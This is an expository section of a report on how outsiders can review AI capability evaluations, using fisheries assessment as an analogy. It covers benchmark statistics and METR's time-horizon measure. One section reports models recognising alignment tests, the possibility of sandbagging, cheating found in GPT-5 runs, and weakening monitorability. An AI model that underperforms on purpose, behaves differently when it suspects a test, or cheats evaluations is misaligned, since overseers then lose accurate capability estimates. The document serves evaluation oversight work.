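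Even a description of the test items can reveal too much. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published a summary of each task in HCAST, one of its task collections, and that only 14 tasks covered an important part of the difficulty range. Many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests, so a developer could improve its result by training on such contests. This doesn't show that any developer did so.

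When the items are secret, outsiders can't find the flawed ones, such as the impossible targets in ExploitGym. This problem has three partial solutions.

The author of a test can publish some items and hold back others of the same kind. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on 100 public items and 62 percent on 100 held-out ones. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries, so the model has probably seen the public items or something close to them. A five-point gap would be weak evidence, because chance would produce one at least that large more than four times in ten. Held-out items become less useful for this comparison if developers keep adjusting their models to improve the held-out score.

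The developer can instead show the reviewer a sample of the test items. If 12 of 100 items are faulty and the reviewer examines 20 drawn at random, the chance of seeing no faulty item is about 6 percent. If only two are faulty, the chance is 64 percent. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes faulty items and, more importantly, that the reviewer draws the sample, because a sample chosen by the developer would show only its better items.

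A third party trusted by both sides can hold all the items, run the test and report the result. METR does roughly this with its own private tasks. Before testing an openly available model, it looks for a hosting company that will not keep a copy of what METR sends, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With this arrangement, the public depends on the third party's judgment of its own items. A commissioner can reduce that dependence by having someone else check a random sample of the items.

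### An expert review of 445 public benchmarks

Bean and colleagues show what outsiders can do when a test is open. They asked whether AI benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that they measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and found 2,189 candidates. An AI model cut these to 522, and 29 experts selected the final 445. For each paper, the experts answered a fixed list of questions about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

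Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78 percent defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. At least 27 percent chose some items because they were easy to obtain, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53 percent) offered evidence that the test measured what it claimed to.

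The figure for statistics is the most useful to a commissioner because the fault it measures is the easiest to fix. Anyone with the scores and the number of items can calculate a margin of error. The missing evidence of validity is more serious because no calculation can supply it afterwards.

Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They judged it generally valid for school mathematics but less convincing as a test of general reasoning. They recommended adding held-out problems and a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the test from their training data. Because the GSM8K problems were public, other researchers had been able to write new ones in the same style. Models did significantly worse on the new problems, which suggests that some models had seen the originals.

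The review is limited because its experts judged papers without rerunning the tests. Only 46 of the papers had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that companies developed but did not publish at a conference, probably including many of those used in release decisions.

Reviewers of a private test can still ask most of the same questions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises them to expect a stated link between each measure and the ability it represents, and warns that a widely used benchmark may not be valid. STREAM recommends that developers report much of this information. But reviewers still need to see some of the test items to judge whether they fit the definition of the ability.

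### Testing a score just below the experts'

Several tests of stock assessments carry over to AI. Suppose a developer's model gets 62 of 100 biology questions right. Experts average 65 percent, and the developer reports that the model is "below expert". The 95 percent interval for the model's score is

$$0.62 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100}} \approx 0.62 \pm 0.095$$

or about 52 to 72 percent. The experts' score is well inside it. To separate 62 from 65 percent with this much confidence, the developer would need about 1,000 questions, even if it knew the experts' average exactly.

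The reviewer first asks for runs with changed settings, the equivalent of sensitivity runs in a stock assessment. With the questions reworded and the time limit changed, the model scores 59, 62 and 64 percent. This five-point spread is larger than the gap the developer's claim depends on.

Next, the reviewer checks the items and finds five with wrong answers in the key. The model had matched the key on one of them, so with those five removed it scores 61 of 95, or 64 percent. The experts had matched the key on two of the five on average, so their score also rises, to 66 percent. The gap shrinks from three points to about two. Checking all 100 items is important because a developer that looked for faults only among the questions its model got right would push the score down, just as re-examining only the unwelcome stock assessments pushes catch limits up.

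Finally, the reviewer asks for stronger elicitation. With a better prompt and a search tool, the model scores 68 percent on the original 100 items, with an interval of about 59 to 77 percent. This result supports neither "below expert" nor "above expert", so the developer can say only that the test does not distinguish the model from the experts.

If the decision depends on whether the model has reached 65 percent, the reviewer can express the results as risks, as a fisheries council does. If the reviewer treats the experts' average as exact, the chance that the model's true score is at least 65 percent is roughly 27 percent based on the first score and about 74 percent based on the second. A council that accepts a 40 percent risk would have gone ahead on the first result and stopped at the second. The interval around the first score gave some warning, but the result changed because the method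 changed, as it did when the second Gray Bank team split the survey series.

The reviewer should also ask how the developer found the better prompt. Suppose the developer tried 20 prompts on the same 100 questions and reported the best result. If every prompt's true score is 62 percent and luck moves each measured score by about three points, the highest of the 20 will average nearly 68 percent. METR avoids this by choosing its tools and prompts on a small development set and then running the model on a separate, larger test set.

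Reviewers can also compare old forecasts with later results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher found that forecasts made on January 14 for all of 2026 looked much too low a month later. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic, though that includes causes other than AI. Both forecasts were too low, but they may not be typical, because people tend to write about forecasts that surprised them. A commissioner could get better evidence by having the developer record a forecast for each new model before testing it. The reviewer would then compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend.

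### METR's time horizons

The nearest thing to a shared measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

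$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,\log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a $b$ of 0.6, the model completes 35 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, is about 48 minutes.

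*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A single scale therefore covers models from 2019 to 2026, which no ordinary AI benchmark does.

METR also publishes its raw results and analysis code while keeping some tasks private, so outsiders can redo the statistics without seeing those tasks. At least two did so in late 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor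 of 2.3 either way, so a 10-hour horizon could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Like the Gray Bank profile, the series estimates the trend well but the scale poorly.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to question the scale in another way. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

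Even when results are shared, reviewers cannot check everything. METR's doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data needed to check this. Reviewers also cannot tell from the scores whether a private task was badly designed.

Changing the tasks also changes the series, much as a new survey vessel does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. METR thought the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It kept the old and new series available separately, so readers can see the break. Long tasks were still scarce. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reported in April that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR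 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

The hardest question is what the hours mean outside the test. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic, and the human sample too small and biased, to show much about real work. METR has acknowledged several differences between its tasks and real ones. Its November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

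METR's time horizon of 27 hours can be compared with companies' own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's. Much of the gap may come from who is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times as fast.

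In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger gap at 80 percent success. He estimates that the real time horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that extrapolations from METR's series are 33 and 41 times as long. Those extrapolations use a different index to predict horizons that METR had not measured, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had also doubled since March, from 23 percent, so a reviewer can reasonably use METR's series as evidence that models are improving fast. If a developer sets a capability threshold in hours, the reviewer should ask whose measure of hours it uses.

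### Models that suspect a test

An AI model can recognize a test and behave differently because of it, whereas a sole that dodges the net isn't trying to change the stock estimate. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI published the figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026.

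The model's suspicion that it was being tested does not show that it changed its behavior, and the institute was not measuring the model's capabilities. But a model that suspects a capability evaluation could deliberately do badly, and its score would then be too low for a reason that no margin of error covers. An obvious check would be to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model mentions a test in 96 percent of runs, however, only about 20 of 500 transcripts would be without such a suspicion, and those might differ in other ways.

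METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two methods it used to check whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming in its evaluation. An AI system read the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not holding back and also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. The first method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and AISI found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The second depends on the developer's honesty. A reviewer who can train the model further can also check whether a little training raises its score sharply, which would suggest that the model had the ability all along.

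### Reviews that finish too late

AI models can also change faster than a review. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will have moved on this far by the end of reviews as long as some of those described earlier:

| Review or delay | Length | Growth in the longest time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum under the EU code | 20 business days | 1.2 times |
| METR's account of the gpt-oss review, after release | 11 weeks | 1.6 times |
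| METR's review of automated research, after the period covered | 16 weeks | 2 times |
| A typical Army Corps review | About a year | 10 times |

The reviewed AI model doesn't improve with time, so a late review can still be accurate. By then, though, the developer may be selling a different model, whereas a fisheries panel that reports a year late is still describing much the same stock.

Even a quick standard test can fall behind model releases. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, partly because staff check for cheating and broken tasks. In mid-2026, it had no published figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which left too few longer tasks to measure the newest models.

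Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than $1 million, excluding task design. At the November rate of progress, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be followed within four months by one that could complete half of those tasks.

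A commissioner can have the test plan reviewed before the model is ready, since a good plan can be used for several models. The verdict on a particular model can expire on a set date, as Florida's acceptance of a hurricane model does, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or test scores approach the maximum. To keep the annual International AI Safety Report current, Bengio and colleagues began publishing shorter updates between editions.

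The review questions can also go out of date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field that changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus. Fisheries reviews have fixed terms of reference, which prevent anyone from dropping an awkward question halfway through. The commissioner of a long AI review could allow new questions on fixed dates and keep that protection by forbidding the removal of old ones.
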